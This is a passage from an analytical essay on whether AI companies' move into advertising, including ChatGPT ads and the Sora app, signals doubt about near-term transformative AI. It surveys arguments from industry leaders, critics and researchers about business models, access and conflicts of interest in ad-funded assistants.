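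Several people replied that the products might help OpenAI reach AGI. A browser gives an AI system practice at carrying out tasks online, and a video model has to learn something about how the physical world works. Hassabis holds a similar view of Google's video generator, Veo. He said in January 2026 that a model able to produce ten or twenty seconds of a realistic scene has some intuitive understanding of how liquids and objects move, and that AGI would need this kind of understanding to make long-term plans. On that view, the research behind Sora was partly research towards AGI, but it is harder to say the same of the app's feed or the compute used to make videos for its users.

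Advertising teaches a model less about the world, but it may not take much away from research. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* estimates that adding ads and health features to ChatGPT takes a couple of hundred engineers, whom OpenAI could pay in shares. This estimate is a guess and doesn't include any loss of trust.

Whether a company that expects transformative AI soon should sell ads depends heavily on how much ads reduce its chance of getting there first. Suppose, for illustration, that getting there first would be worth $10 trillion to a company, and that an advertising business would be worth $100 billion, but only if transformative AI does not come soon. If selling ads lowers the company's chance of being first by one percentage point, it costs the company an average of $100 billion if transformative AI does come soon. Ads are then worth selling only if the company thinks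 the chance of transformative AI coming soon is below 50%. If ads lower the company's chance of being first by only a tenth of a percentage point, the average cost is $10 billion, and even a company that is 90% sure transformative AI is coming soon should sell them.

Ads could also improve the company's chances by bringing in revenue to spend on compute, though for OpenAI this is still mostly a hope for later years.

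### Hassabis's question at Davos

A few days after OpenAI announced its plan for ads in January 2026, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz interviewed Demis Hassabis at Davos and asked him about both AGI and ads (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*).

Kantrowitz brought up Altman's wish that everyone would agree that AI had already "whooshed by" AGI. Hassabis flatly disagreed and said AGI should not become "a marketing term for commercial gain". Kantrowitz later repeated a joke from social media that people whose business model is advertising must be nowhere close to AGI. "I think those are tells," Hassabis replied. He said it was reasonable to ask, if AGI was around the corner, "why would you bother with ads then?"

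So Hassabis neither came up with the argument nor developed it. His question depends on the third premise, specifically the word "soon", so his target is narrower than Newport's. He was talking about people who claim that AGI is very near, while his own estimate was five to ten years.

Hassabis, though, runs a rival laboratory inside an advertising company, and he gains if people see ChatGPT's ads as a sign of weakness. He also said at Davos that he was "a little bit surprised" OpenAI had moved into ads so early, while granting that ads had paid for much of the consumer internet. The Irish Times recommended taking his comments with a large pinch of salt, because Google can subsidise Gemini from its existing advertising business. These commercial interests are a reason to doubt his account of OpenAI's motives, but his question still needs an answer.

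In September 2026, three days after celebrating a $1 billion advertising run rate, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (quoted in Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler, a technology columnist, concluded that AGI had become a marketing term, which was also Hassabis's complaint.

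If AGI in Brockman's sense can arrive while OpenAI is still opening new advertising markets, it is probably not the kind of AI that the first premise describes. The ads would then suggest that Brockman was claiming less than many listeners would assume, and would be no evidence that he was insincere.

### Doubt, a change of mind or a stall

The claim that the companies do not expect transformative AI soon can mean three things, and the critics differ on which one they mean.

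The weakest version of this view is that the leaders are less sure than they sound. An executive who privately gives transformative AI a 60% chance of arriving soon, but talks as if it were certain, has good reason to build an ordinary business as well. Hassabis's remark about "tells" implies little more than this. One LessWrong commenter makes a similar point, suggesting that OpenAI wants to be able to survive as an ordinary technology company in case AGI takes decades. The leaders need not have changed their minds, since they may have had the same doubts all along.

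Newport goes further and says that OpenAI came to a realisation, so he needs evidence that its leaders' beliefs changed. Their attitude to ads did change. In May 2024 Altman described combining ads with AI as "uniquely unsettling" and called advertising "a last resort". Twenty months later OpenAI announced its ads. But a company can turn to a last resort because it needs money, without having lost faith in its technology. Altman gave roughly this explanation when people complained about Sora. The Independent quoted him as saying it was nice to make people smile along the way and "hopefully make some money given all that compute need". He would presumably have said the same thing if he had lost faith, so his answer is weak evidence that he hasn't.

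The strongest version of this view is that progress itself has stalled. Another LessWrong reply calls this the simplest answer. It argues that OpenAI could have chased people's attention from 2023 onwards but held back while it had more promising options, and that by 2025 those had all failed. Returns from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of text, had supposedly run out, and models that reason at length were too inefficient to scale. This conclusion also assumes that the company's leaders can tell when progress has stalled and act on it. Later evidence has weakened the argument. Hassabis said in January 2026 that pretraining was still bringing improvements, and AI advanced quickly through the rest of the year.

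Some business writers make a related argument about customers. Parmy Olson (2025) wrote in *OpenAI’s Porn Pivot Is Problematic — But Lucrative* that businesses had struggled to make OpenAI's technology useful, leaving the company to make money from its 800 million weekly users. In *What is OpenAI?*, published on Where's Your Ed At, the industry critic Ed Zitron calls OpenAI a "boring (and bad!) software business" and mocks its projection that agents and revenue from free users would start to matter in 2027. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, quoted in Willison (2026), suspected that OpenAI talked about a gap between what its models can do and what people do with them to avoid admitting that it had not found a product people clearly need.

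These writers could be right about customers even if OpenAI's leaders sincerely expect to transform the economy, because a product can sell poorly for years before it becomes good enough to change anything. Olson's version looks weaker now that businesses and developers bring in around half of OpenAI's revenue. Evans also saw the ads as a way for OpenAI to give its latest and most expensive models to people who don't pay, in the hope that these people will find more uses for them.

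Sceptics apply the same style of argument to much more than ads. *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy* lists fourteen versions, including that if superintelligence were near, Anthropic would not be hiring software developers, OpenAI's employees would not be selling their shares, and Google would not be renting its AI chips to Anthropic. The post objects that sceptics count both hiring and cost-cutting against the companies. That is a fair objection to anyone who accepts the whole list. It has less force against Green, who said he would expect a company with such powerful AI to sell the work that people are now paid to do.

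## The views that see no conflict

OpenAI answers critics like Green by saying that a company has to pay for such an AI before it can sell the AI's work, and that ads and consumer products help fund it. Its executives add that advertising lets people use the technology for free. Other writers, who doubt much of what the industry predicts, find the ads unsurprising because they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, and companies need income sooner.

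### Altman's reply to the critics of Sora

Before OpenAI launched Sora, a feed of short videos, Altman had been saying that enormous amounts of money and computing power might produce an AI that could help cure cancer. Critics on X asked what Sora had to do with that. In October 2025 Altman replied that OpenAI did mostly need capital to build AI that can do science, and that it was focused on AGI "with almost all of our research effort", according to Mezha's *Sam Altman explained OpenAI's need for investment*. He said that people had made the same complaint in 2022, asking who needed ChatGPT and where AGI was, and that "reality is nuanced when it comes to optimal trajectories for a company".

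ChatGPT did bring OpenAI its users and much of its revenue, which shows that outsiders can mistake a useful product for a distraction, but not that Sora was useful. Altman's claim about research effort also leaves out the engineers who build products and the compute that serves users, which together accounted for most of Sora's costs.

Altman went further in *Sam Altman on Sora, Energy, and Building an AI Empire*, an interview with a16z, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI. Like Hassabis, he thought that models able to simulate the world would matter to AGI, and he argued that society and technology "have to co-evolve". People had ignored OpenAI's talk of AGI until using ChatGPT made them take it seriously. Altman wanted Sora to do the same for video, so that people would get used to convincing fakes before they were everywhere. He also thought there should be some fun along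 the way.

Altman said Sora would get only a small part of OpenAI's compute. He also said OpenAI almost always gives research priority over products when both need chips, though it sometimes lends a few to products when a new feature goes viral. If that is accurate, Sora took little away from work on AGI, but outsiders mostly can't verify it.

The interviewers also reminded Altman of his 2019 promise to ask a future AGI how to earn investors a return. He didn't take it back, and said that OpenAI had asked its current model several times what the company should do, and that the model had produced a good answer that OpenAI's staff had missed. But by then OpenAI needed revenue to reach AGI, so it couldn't wait for an AGI to tell it how to earn that revenue.

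OpenAI could put off the question in 2019 partly because years of very low interest rates had accustomed investors to backing ambitious companies without sound business plans (Merchant, 2024, *AI Generated Business*). It was also still a small research laboratory. By October 2025 it had signed computing deals worth about a trillion dollars. When asked who would pay for them, Altman answered, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it" (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*).

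### Money for compute

Friar describes OpenAI's business as a loop. Compute makes better models possible, better models attract more users, users bring in revenue, and the revenue pays for more compute. As evidence, Friar reports that OpenAI's compute grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. That is about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in each of the three years. At the same ratio, the $2 billion run rate for advertising would correspond to 0.2 gigawatts, all the compute OpenAI had in 2023.

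These figures don't show that revenue paid for the compute. OpenAI runs at a loss, so investors must have paid for part of it. Friar herself stresses that compute leads to revenue, and believes that more compute would have brought in more.

The argument assumes that more compute will produce AI worth far more than today's. Altman acknowledged this to a16z, saying that if OpenAI had only its current model, it would still be expanding because it could not meet demand, but it "would not be going this aggressive".

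Advertising could matter to OpenAI even if it brings in far less than the company loses, because revenue can help a company raise much more than it earns. If investors valued OpenAI at ten times its annual revenue, for instance, $2 billion in annual advertising revenue would add $20 billion to its value, and it could sell shares at the higher price.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology business newsletter Stratechery, notes in *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* that Meta pushed more short videos to its users and showed more ads on Facebook in the same quarter that it publicly raised its spending on superintelligence. He doubts that this was a coincidence, because Meta had learned that investors tolerate expensive long-term projects when short-term results are good. If he is right, ads can matter to an AI project even if they pay for little of it directly.

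The argument that these products help pay for AGI works better for ads in ChatGPT than for Sora. Within days of Sora's launch, Altman wrote in *Sora update #1* that OpenAI would "have to somehow make money for video generation", because people were making far more videos than it had expected, often for tiny audiences. He told Thompson that no advertising model could cover the cost of people making memes for three friends, and that some users would have to pay for each video. A product that loses money every time someone uses it can't help fund AGI, so the case for Sora had to rest on its other justifications.

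### Access for people who do not pay

When Fidji Simo, then OpenAI's head of applications, announced the ads in January 2026, she wrote that who gets to use powerful AI will determine whether it expands opportunity or reinforces existing divides. Ads would let more people use ChatGPT with fewer limits, or without paying at all. Friar put it more bluntly at Davos a few days later, saying OpenAI's mission was to benefit humanity, "not for the benefit of humanity who can pay", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CFO Defends Ads in ChatGPT as ‘Strong Business Model’* (2026).

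On this view, the more a company expects AI to do for people, the worse it is to leave out those who can't afford a subscription. Great hopes for AI are therefore a reason to run ads, whereas the critics think a company with such hopes would not bother with them. In *An Interview with Ben Thompson by John Collison*, Thompson asked how anyone could believe that AI makes the world better and not embrace ads. Serving AI is expensive, he argued, and the free version is much worse than the paid one, so people without much money gain a lot if advertisers pay for something better. a16z's *Putting ads in AI* (2026) repeats an old argument of the firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen, that opposing ads on principle means opposing broad access.

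OpenAI also has a political version of the argument. Its *Our principles* contrasts a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power is spread among many people, and gives the second as a reason to put AI in as many hands as possible. Free access helps spread power only up to a point, because OpenAI still controls the model that everyone is using.

The case for access assumes that free users get more with ads than they would without them. ChatGPT provides some evidence for this, since free users who opt out of ads get fewer messages. But OpenAI sets both limits, so the difference shows what it has chosen to offer, not necessarily what it could afford.

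Advertisers, however, pay most to reach people with money to spend. A student in a poor country may need free access more than an office worker in Chicago does, but is worth much less to advertisers. If each country's ad revenue had to fund its own users' service, the people who most needed help would get the worst service. A company can avoid this by pooling its revenue across countries. Google offers much the same search engine everywhere, and Thompson says ads let a president and a man on the street use the same one. OpenAI could choose to do the same, but Simo's announcement promised wider access without setting a minimum standard for the free tier.

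### Habit and data

Thompson had been urging OpenAI to sell ads long before it did. He called its failure to launch them "a dereliction of business duty" in Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI*, published on December 1, 2025. His argument is about how a company with hundreds of millions of users holds off a rival as rich as Google, and it has little to do with AGI.

Thompson argues that the more separate users a company has, the safer it is from competitors. Nvidia sells most of its AI chips to a small number of very large companies, and the head of any one of them can order its engineers to switch to another chip. A competitor to ChatGPT has to change the habits of 800 million people one at a time, because nobody can order them all to switch. In Thompson's view, the best way to get a huge number of users is to charge them nothing and sell ads.

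He also thinks ads would improve ChatGPT. A better free service would attract more use, which would give OpenAI more feedback to learn from. Ads would show what people buy, which would help the assistant understand each user and could lead to better answers. Ads could also eventually earn more than subscriptions, because a subscription brings in a fixed amount, while what advertisers might pay to reach a free user has no fixed limit. This last advantage is theoretical for now, since ads bring in far less per user than a subscription does.

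All of this assumes that leading the consumer market matters for a company trying to build AGI. Anthropic's growth without ads suggests that it may not. Knowing which coffee machine someone bought also seems unlikely to help an AI make scientific discoveries. Thompson could reply that OpenAI wants to build more than an automated scientist. Altman told a16z that he wanted to offer people a personal AI that gets to know them. Data on shopping habits would help OpenAI build that, whether or not they bring AGI closer.

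When OpenAI finally announced its ads, Thompson told Collison they were "terrible", because OpenAI planned to choose each ad to fit the conversation. That limits the market to conversations that match something an advertiser is selling, and it makes users wonder whether the ad has affected the answer. He would prefer ads based on a broad profile of the user, as on Instagram, which don't have to relate to the question. Mobile Dev Memo's *Understanding the privileged position of chatbot advertising* is more optimistic about the format, and argues that under the best conditions a chatbot can target ads more broadly than other digital advertising can.

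### Insurance in case AGI comes late

A company might also sell ads in case AGI arrives later than it predicted, because it signs contracts for compute years in advance and would still owe the money.

Suppose an AI company's leaders think there is an 80% chance that AGI will come soon enough to cover the company's costs, and that otherwise the company will fail. If an advertising business would save the company in half of the cases where AGI is late, its chance of survival rises from 80% to 90%. In those cases, the company could also keep working on AGI instead of going bankrupt before building it. So even leaders who care only about AGI have a reason to build an advertising business as insurance, and they have to start early because it takes years to grow.

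OpenAI's leaders don't seem to make this argument in public. The a16z interviewers asked Altman which of the company's bets were steps towards AGI and which were hedges against uncertainty. He explained why Sora was relevant to AGI and named no hedges. Friar comes closest when she writes that OpenAI commits capital in stages, as demand appears, to avoid "locking in more of the future than the market has earned". Simo wrote that the company believes in having several sources of revenue. Executives asking investors for huge sums have an obvious reason not to dwell on what happens if AGI is late.

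Advertising is useful insurance only if it brings in enough money, and today's ad revenue would not keep OpenAI going for long. But ads would not have to cover losses as large as today's. If AGI looked far off, OpenAI could stop training such expensive models and try to live off its existing products, and its advertising business might be much bigger by then. How well this would work depends on whether OpenAI could get out of its computing contracts, which is where Friar's flexibility would matter most.

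### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor oppose treating AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. Ads look like a strange business model for AI when it is pictured that way. Narayanan and Kapoor also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, though both transformed the economy.

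In their argument about speed, Narayanan and Kapoor divide the spread of a technology into three stages. A review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, uses legal research as an example. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms everywhere to adopt the tool is diffusion, which involves much broader social changes. Most advances in generative AI so far have been inventions, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take far longer. In slides on the same work, Narayanan writes that AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades."

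If so, AI companies will spend many years selling useful but imperfect products and will need the same sources of income as other technology companies. The internet is a good precedent, because it changed the world and advertising paid for much of it.

Narayanan and Kapoor saw the companies moving this way before ChatGPT had ads. In August 2024 they published an essay called *AI companies are pivoting from creating gods to building products. Good.* Newport saw a similar change a year later and took it as a sign that OpenAI had lost faith in its technology. Narayanan and Kapoor thought the change was healthy, because inventions do little for anyone until somebody turns them into products.

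They have since applied the idea more widely. In May 2025 they argued that AGI is not a milestone, because no level of capability would set off sudden effects on the world. If they are right, the world would look much the same the day after AGI arrived, which makes Hassabis's question about why anyone would bother with ads if AGI were around the corner much weaker. In 2026 they argued that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't, and, with Justin Curl, that it will not automatically make legal services cheaper. An August 2026 essay, based on two case studies, found that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. Such findings can go out of date within months, but their main argument does not depend on them. It is about how quickly people and institutions change, and they could keep changing slowly even if the models improve very fast.

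The argument assumes that AI will not greatly speed up its own adoption. But an AI agent may be able to redesign an office's work and then do it, whereas electricity could not rewire a factory. Revenue figures also give some reason for doubt. Anthropic's run rate in May 2026 was nearly five times its revenue for all of 2025, which is very fast growth for a technology that is supposed to take decades to spread. Still, a business can spend a lot on AI long before it reorganises its work around the technology.

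A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, argues that the historical comparison fails. When machines replaced human muscle, people moved to jobs that used their brains, but it isn't clear what they would move to if machines replace brains as well. But the post also interprets Narayanan as expecting AGI, or something very like it, to develop gradually over the next few decades. If so, he disagrees with the industry largely about pace, which is what matters to someone planning a business. Even *AI is Not Normal Technology*, which argues that AI could change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology, grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right about the labour market in 2035, and advertising could earn a great deal before then.

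Narayanan and Kapoor's view makes the ads look sensible, but only because they deny that AI will change the economy as quickly as Amodei and others have forecast. Their view therefore does little to defend the companies' predictions.

### Zuckerberg's case for entertainment

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, expects superintelligence soon and still thinks people will want much of what Meta sells. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would probably decide its path. He claimed that others in the industry want to automate all valuable work and have people live on a dole, whereas he wanted to give everyone a personal superintelligence to use for their own purposes.

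Zuckerberg pointed out that 200 years ago, 90% of people farmed to survive. As technology freed people from farming, they spent more time on creativity, culture, relationships and enjoying life. He expected that, if the trend continues, people will spend less time in productivity software and "more time creating and connecting". On this view, entertainment would be a bigger part of life in a transformed economy, so a company preparing for that economy has good reason to work on it.

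Altman had made a similar comparison a month earlier in *The Gentle Singularity*, writing that a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs and are only playing games to entertain ourselves. He also expected people in the 2030s to keep playing games and expressing their creativity.

Sora's first weeks gave this idea some support. An old rule of thumb is that only 1% of the people on an online service create anything, but Altman told Thompson that more than 30% of Sora's active users were making videos in its first few days. Thompson at first dismissed the app as a parlour trick, then decided that it might be the most exciting use of AI so far, because it gave a creative outlet to people who had never had the skill or equipment to make a video. But Sora was then new, fashionable and open only by invitation, so its early use is weak evidence of what people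 would do with years of free time.

The letter assumes that people freed from work will still have an income, and that they will want to spend their time on products like Meta's. Goldman (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg is pouring billions of dollars into AI ‘superintelligence’*, asked why the pitch felt so underwhelming. The future Zuckerberg describes suits Meta, which already makes its money from people's leisure. But Vibes, the feed of AI-generated videos that Meta launched two months later, did not fit his description very well. Thompson thought Vibes was for people who want to lie back and watch, while Sora was for people who want to make things.

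Zuckerberg could answer that people with more leisure will spend it on both creative work and entertainment. The descendants of those farmers took up painting and music, but they also watch a lot of television. Thompson himself preferred watching Vibes, which he found relaxing after days spent writing.

### How fast each view needs change to come

OpenAI's financial case works best if transformative AI comes fairly soon. Borrowing and spending on the scale of a trillion dollars makes sense only if the AI earns enough to cover it, and ads are meant to help fund the company until then. Narayanan and Kapoor's case depends on change being slow. Someone who accepts both has to explain how AI can change the world slowly enough for advertising to remain a good business, yet quickly enough to pay for the data centres.

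In *The Gentle Singularity*, Altman wrote that "the takeoff has started", but he told a16z that AGI would come "whooshing by" and the world would change less than people expect, because societies adapt so well. These statements are compatible if AI's abilities grow quickly while the economy takes much longer to make use of them. In that case, people would still be shopping and looking at ads for years after AGI arrived. But customers would also take years to find enough uses for the compute, while OpenAI's payments for it fell due on schedule. Advertising would then have to grow to many times its present size and become one of the company's main sources of income.

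## The view that capable assistants and advertising should not mix

Some critics think that if advertising in ChatGPT does grow that much, the growth itself will be the problem. They worry that the more capable and trusted an assistant becomes, the more harm its maker can cause by taking money from sellers as well as users. They see no contradiction in a company selling ads while it builds transformative AI.

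### Brin and Page's warning about search

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, made an early version of this argument while they were doctoral students at Stanford. Their paper describing their prototype search engine, *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine* (1998), includes an appendix on advertising. In it, they predicted that search engines funded by ads would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers".

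The first result for "cellular phone" on Brin and Page's prototype was a study of how phone calls distract drivers. A search engine that took money from phone companies would have had trouble justifying that result to them. Brin and Page had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage when someone searched for the airline by name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to its name, which it would not have needed on a better search engine. The two argued that the better a search engine is, the fewer ads people need to find what they want. They made an exception for advertisers who have something new to offer or want customers to switch products.

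Brin and Page expected subtle bias to last longer than obvious bias. The search engine OpenText had reportedly sold places at the top of its results, and the uproar helped end it. But a search engine could give friendly companies a slightly higher score and competitors a slightly lower one, and hardly anyone could tell. They concluded that there should be a competitive, transparent search engine run by academics.

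Google instead became a company, and it started selling search ads in 2000. It avoided OpenText's mistake by labelling the ads and keeping them apart from the ordinary results. It has since put ads in many more places. *Google AI Mode gains local retailer ads after Search growth slows* (Rijo, 2026) reports four sponsored placements in a single answer from Google's conversational search. It is harder to establish whether advertising has also biased Google's unpaid results because, as Brin and Page wrote, even experts find it very difficult to evaluate a search engine.

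John Battelle, who has written about the search industry for decades, thought ChatGPT's first ads looked harmless and had started almost exactly as Google's did 25 years earlier. In *First Look at OpenAI Ads* (2026), he expected them to become far more sophisticated within a few years and noted that OpenAI had reserved the right to add new formats and ways to buy ads.

### Anthropic's reasons for refusing ads

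In February 2026 Anthropic promised to keep Claude free of ads and explained why in *Claude is a space to think*. The company objected to ads in conversations with an assistant but not to advertising in general, and said it had run ad campaigns of its own.

One of Anthropic's reasons for keeping ads out of Claude was how much people disclose to it. Anthropic analysed conversations with Claude and found that an "appreciable portion" were about sensitive or deeply personal matters, though it gave no percentage. It thought ads would be out of place in those conversations and that such openness makes people easier to influence.

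Another reason was that ads reward a company for keeping people in the app, even if the ads appear in a separate box and never affect an answer. The most useful conversation may be a short one, but the company can show more ads when people stay longer.

Anthropic also wanted Claude to work only for the user. If someone mentions sleeping badly, an assistant without ads would ask about stress, habits and the bedroom. One with ads would also have a reason to look for a chance to sell something. Helping the user and selling often lead to the same advice, but when they don't, the user may not be able to tell which aim produced the answer. Anthropic still expects Claude to help people compare and buy products, provided the user starts the process.

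A less familiar reason was that developers do not yet fully understand how the goals they train a model on shape its behaviour, so a model trained with advertising in mind might behave in ways nobody planned. This risk is smaller for ChatGPT as it now works, because a separate system chooses the ads, but it would grow if OpenAI trained the model that writes the answers to increase sales or time spent in the app.

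Anthropic granted that ads users choose to see might avoid some of these problems, but argued that advertising tends to spread once a company's revenue targets depend on it.

### Hitzig's resignation from OpenAI

Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI on February 9, 2026, the day the company began testing ads. She had worked there for two years on safety policies and on how the company built and priced its models. She explained her decision in a *New York Times* essay, "OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit." According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she did not think ads were wrong in themselves, since models are expensive to run.

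She wrote that people had already told ChatGPT about their medical fears, relationship troubles and beliefs about God, partly because they thought it had "no ulterior agenda". Advertising built on these confidences, she warned, could manipulate users "in ways we don’t have the tools to understand, let alone prevent", as quoted in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous*.

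Hitzig compared OpenAI to Facebook, which had promised users control over their data and a vote on its policies, then weakened those commitments. She thought OpenAI's first ads would probably follow its rules but doubted that later ones would, because the company was "building an economic engine that creates strong incentives to override its own rules".

It is not yet clear whether she was right. OpenAI has expanded its advertising, but the ads still appear outside the answers, as the company promised.

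Hitzig also argued that OpenAI had offered a false choice between showing ads and shutting out people who cannot pay. She proposed three alternatives:

- Profits from one group of customers, such as businesses, could pay for other people's free use.
- If a company does sell ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it uses people's data.
- A trust or cooperative with a legal duty to act in users' interests could control the data instead. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* traces this idea to Swiss data cooperatives.

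By a rough calculation, OpenAI could replace its current ad revenue by charging business customers 8% more. If they bring in half of its $50 billion run rate, the increase would raise $2 billion a year, as much as ads were bringing in before the holidays. But some customers would leave for Google or Anthropic, and OpenAI hopes ads will eventually earn far more. Outside oversight could also disappoint. Gizmodo notes that Meta set up an Oversight Board and then routinely ignored it.

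### Hassabis on trusting an assistant

Hassabis asked why a company close to AGI would bother with ads, and he also worried about trust. In January 2026 he told Axios, in *DeepMind CEO "surprised" OpenAI moved so fast on ads*, that an assistant should ideally be technology "that works for you as an individual", and he did not think anyone had fully worked out how ads fit into that. According to heise's *Google*, he also said that people who rely on an assistant that knows a lot about them will want to be sure its recommendations are unbiased.

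He thought search was different because people who search have already shown what they want, so a relevant ad can help them. He also thought ads in assistants could be "done right", as Search Engine Journal's *Why Google Gemini Has No Ads Yet* reports.

Google now seems to be preparing to put ads in its Gemini app. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found that Google DeepMind was looking for an engineering director to lead this work, which involved recognising when a user showed interest in buying something over several turns of conversation. After reporters asked about the job, Google changed its title to one about monetising the app but kept the duties the same (Dergarabedian, 2026, *Google planea anuncios en Gemini con datos de chats*). Google has set no launch date (Dosi, 2026, *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*), and the app still had no ads on December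 6 (Zoltan, 2026, *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?*).

Hassabis had said only that Google had no current plans, so the job advert does not contradict him. But it suggests his worry about trust may delay ads in Gemini without ruling them out. His distinction between search and assistants is also becoming less clear, because people can already hold a conversation with AI Mode, where Google shows ads.

### An adviser with two paymasters

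Economists and lawyers would call this a conflict of interest between an agent and a principal. Here an agent is anyone who acts on another's behalf, such as a doctor or a financial adviser, and the principal is the person they act for. The principal usually knows less than the agent, which is why they want advice and why they may not notice when it serves someone else.

The law often regulates conflicts of interest among human advisers. Investment advisers in the United States must disclose theirs. Since the end of 2012, British rules have barred financial advisers from taking commission on the investment products they recommend to ordinary savers. American law goes further in medicine, where it is a crime to pay a doctor for referring patients to services that Medicare covers.

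ChatGPT's present ads are less like a commission than like posters in a doctor's waiting room, which need not affect the diagnosis. But a doctor who was paid each time a patient looked at a poster would have a reason to keep patients waiting. Anthropic has a similar worry, that ads would give an AI company a reason to keep users talking to its assistant for longer.

An AI assistant differs from a human adviser in ways that could make a conflict of interest more harmful:

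- It may have years of a person's conversations to draw on, and perhaps other data too. In October 2026 Google clarified that it could use information people share with some of its AI services to personalise ads, including material from Gmail and Photos, according to Slashdot's *Google Says Gmail and Photos Data Shared with AI Search* (2026).
- A dishonest financial adviser can mislead a few hundred clients, but ChatGPT has more than a billion users, and so does Gemini, as Southern (2026) reports in *Google Gemini Passes 1B Monthly Users, 63% Now Use Voice*.
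- It can word each sentence to suit the person reading it, so no two users need see the same sales pitch.

Qiu and Mei (2026), in *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention*, offer a way to define the harm. They measure commercial influence as the difference between two probabilities:

influence = P(x | do(π), u, c) − P(x | do(∅), u, c)

Here x is a product, u is the user's preferences and c is the context, such as the conversation so far. The first probability is the chance that the assistant recommends the product, or that the user chooses it, after a commercial intervention (π). The second is the chance without one (∅).

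Suppose an assistant would recommend a certain desk in 10% of conversations about back pain, and a payment from the desk's manufacturer raises this to 14%. If 10 million people have such a conversation each week, the payment produces 400,000 extra recommendations a week. Each person sees only one answer, which could easily have been the same without the payment, so nobody can spot the bias from their own experience.

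Naming a product is also the easiest kind of influence to detect, though experiments have shown that people often miss ads woven into a chatbot's text. Qiu and Mei list three other kinds that are harder to see. An assistant could frame the subject in a seller's favour, for example by describing standing desks as the obvious cure for a sore back. It could steer the user towards an action, such as buying from a particular shop. Or it could gradually change what the user wants. Disclosure works badly for these three, because users "cannot discount what they cannot perceive". As of May 2026, Qiu and Mei knew of no major company that publicly described selling any of them, or selling mentions inside an answer.

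Capability matters because people check a good adviser less. Someone buying a desk will probably read a few reviews if their assistant is mediocre, but may let it place the order if it has been right for a year. The same small bias toward advertisers then changes more decisions, and more important ones if the person also relies on the assistant to choose a mortgage or a medical treatment. Better assistants may also be worth more to advertisers, as Ji and colleagues assume.

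An AI adviser is easier to check for bias than a human one, because an investigator can ask it the same question a thousand times, with and without a sponsor, and compare the answers. The comparison is much harder when answers depend on a user's private history.

### Replies to the argument

Altman's best-known reply was to Anthropic, which had promoted its promise with Super Bowl commercials that said "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." In one, a man asks a muscular trainer for help getting a six-pack, and the trainer, talking like a chatbot, slips in a plug for shoe insoles. Altman called the commercials funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's main rule forbids ads of that kind. He added that users would reject such ads, according to Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026). Users probably would reject anything that crude, but they can punish only the bias they notice,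 which is why Brin and Page worried more about subtle bias.

Altman's stronger point was about access. "Anthropic serves an expensive product to rich people," he wrote, whereas OpenAI wanted to reach billions who cannot pay for subscriptions. He said ChatGPT had more free users in Texas than Claude had users in the whole United States. Claude does have a free version, so Anthropic already uses money from some customers to pay for other people's use, as Hitzig proposed. It also offers discounts to nonprofits and has said it may consider cheaper plans. But doing this for a billion people would cost far more. People who would otherwise have no assistant may still be better off with a slightly biased one.

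Avoiding ads also does not remove every bad incentive. A company that sells subscriptions gains when customers feel unable to cope without its product, and one that charges developers by the token earns more from longer answers. Still, an extra hour of chat can bring in money from ads, but it brings in nothing from a subscriber on a flat fee. The company wants that customer to stay subscribed, but it receives the same $20 for ten conversations or a thousand, and the thousand cost more to provide.

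Labelled ads can also be useful. Someone with a sore back may be glad to learn about a desk they had never heard of, and a small manufacturer may have no other way to reach them. Qiu and Mei accept that some commercial influence helps people who are short of time or overwhelmed by choices. Most users seem willing to put up with ads. In a survey by the research firm Forrester, cited by Gizmodo, 83% said they would keep using free ChatGPT with ads. But people may tolerate an ad without knowing how the company chose it.

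Finally, Anthropic gives up little by refusing ads, because it earns most of its money from businesses. Even if Claude had 100 million free users and earned the same $1.70 a year from each as ChatGPT does, ads would bring in $170 million, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's $47 billion run rate in May. Refusing them may even help it win business customers who care about confidentiality. Its promise is therefore weak evidence of what it would do if it depended on free users as much as OpenAI does. Its reasons could still be correct, but it has not ruled out changing its mind and has said only that it would be open about why.

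## What a company's choice of revenue says about its beliefs

Newport and Hassabis both used what OpenAI sells to infer what its leaders expect. But a company may sell ads whether or not it has lost faith in its technology. The ads are evidence of disbelief only to the extent that a company that had lost faith would be more likely to sell them.

### Bayes' rule with invented numbers

Bayes' rule is the formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. Suppose 200 companies make AI assistants. Believers, who privately expect transformative AI within about five years, lead 100 of them, and sceptics, who don't, lead the other 100. An observer who knows nothing else about a company should put the chance that believers lead it at 50%.

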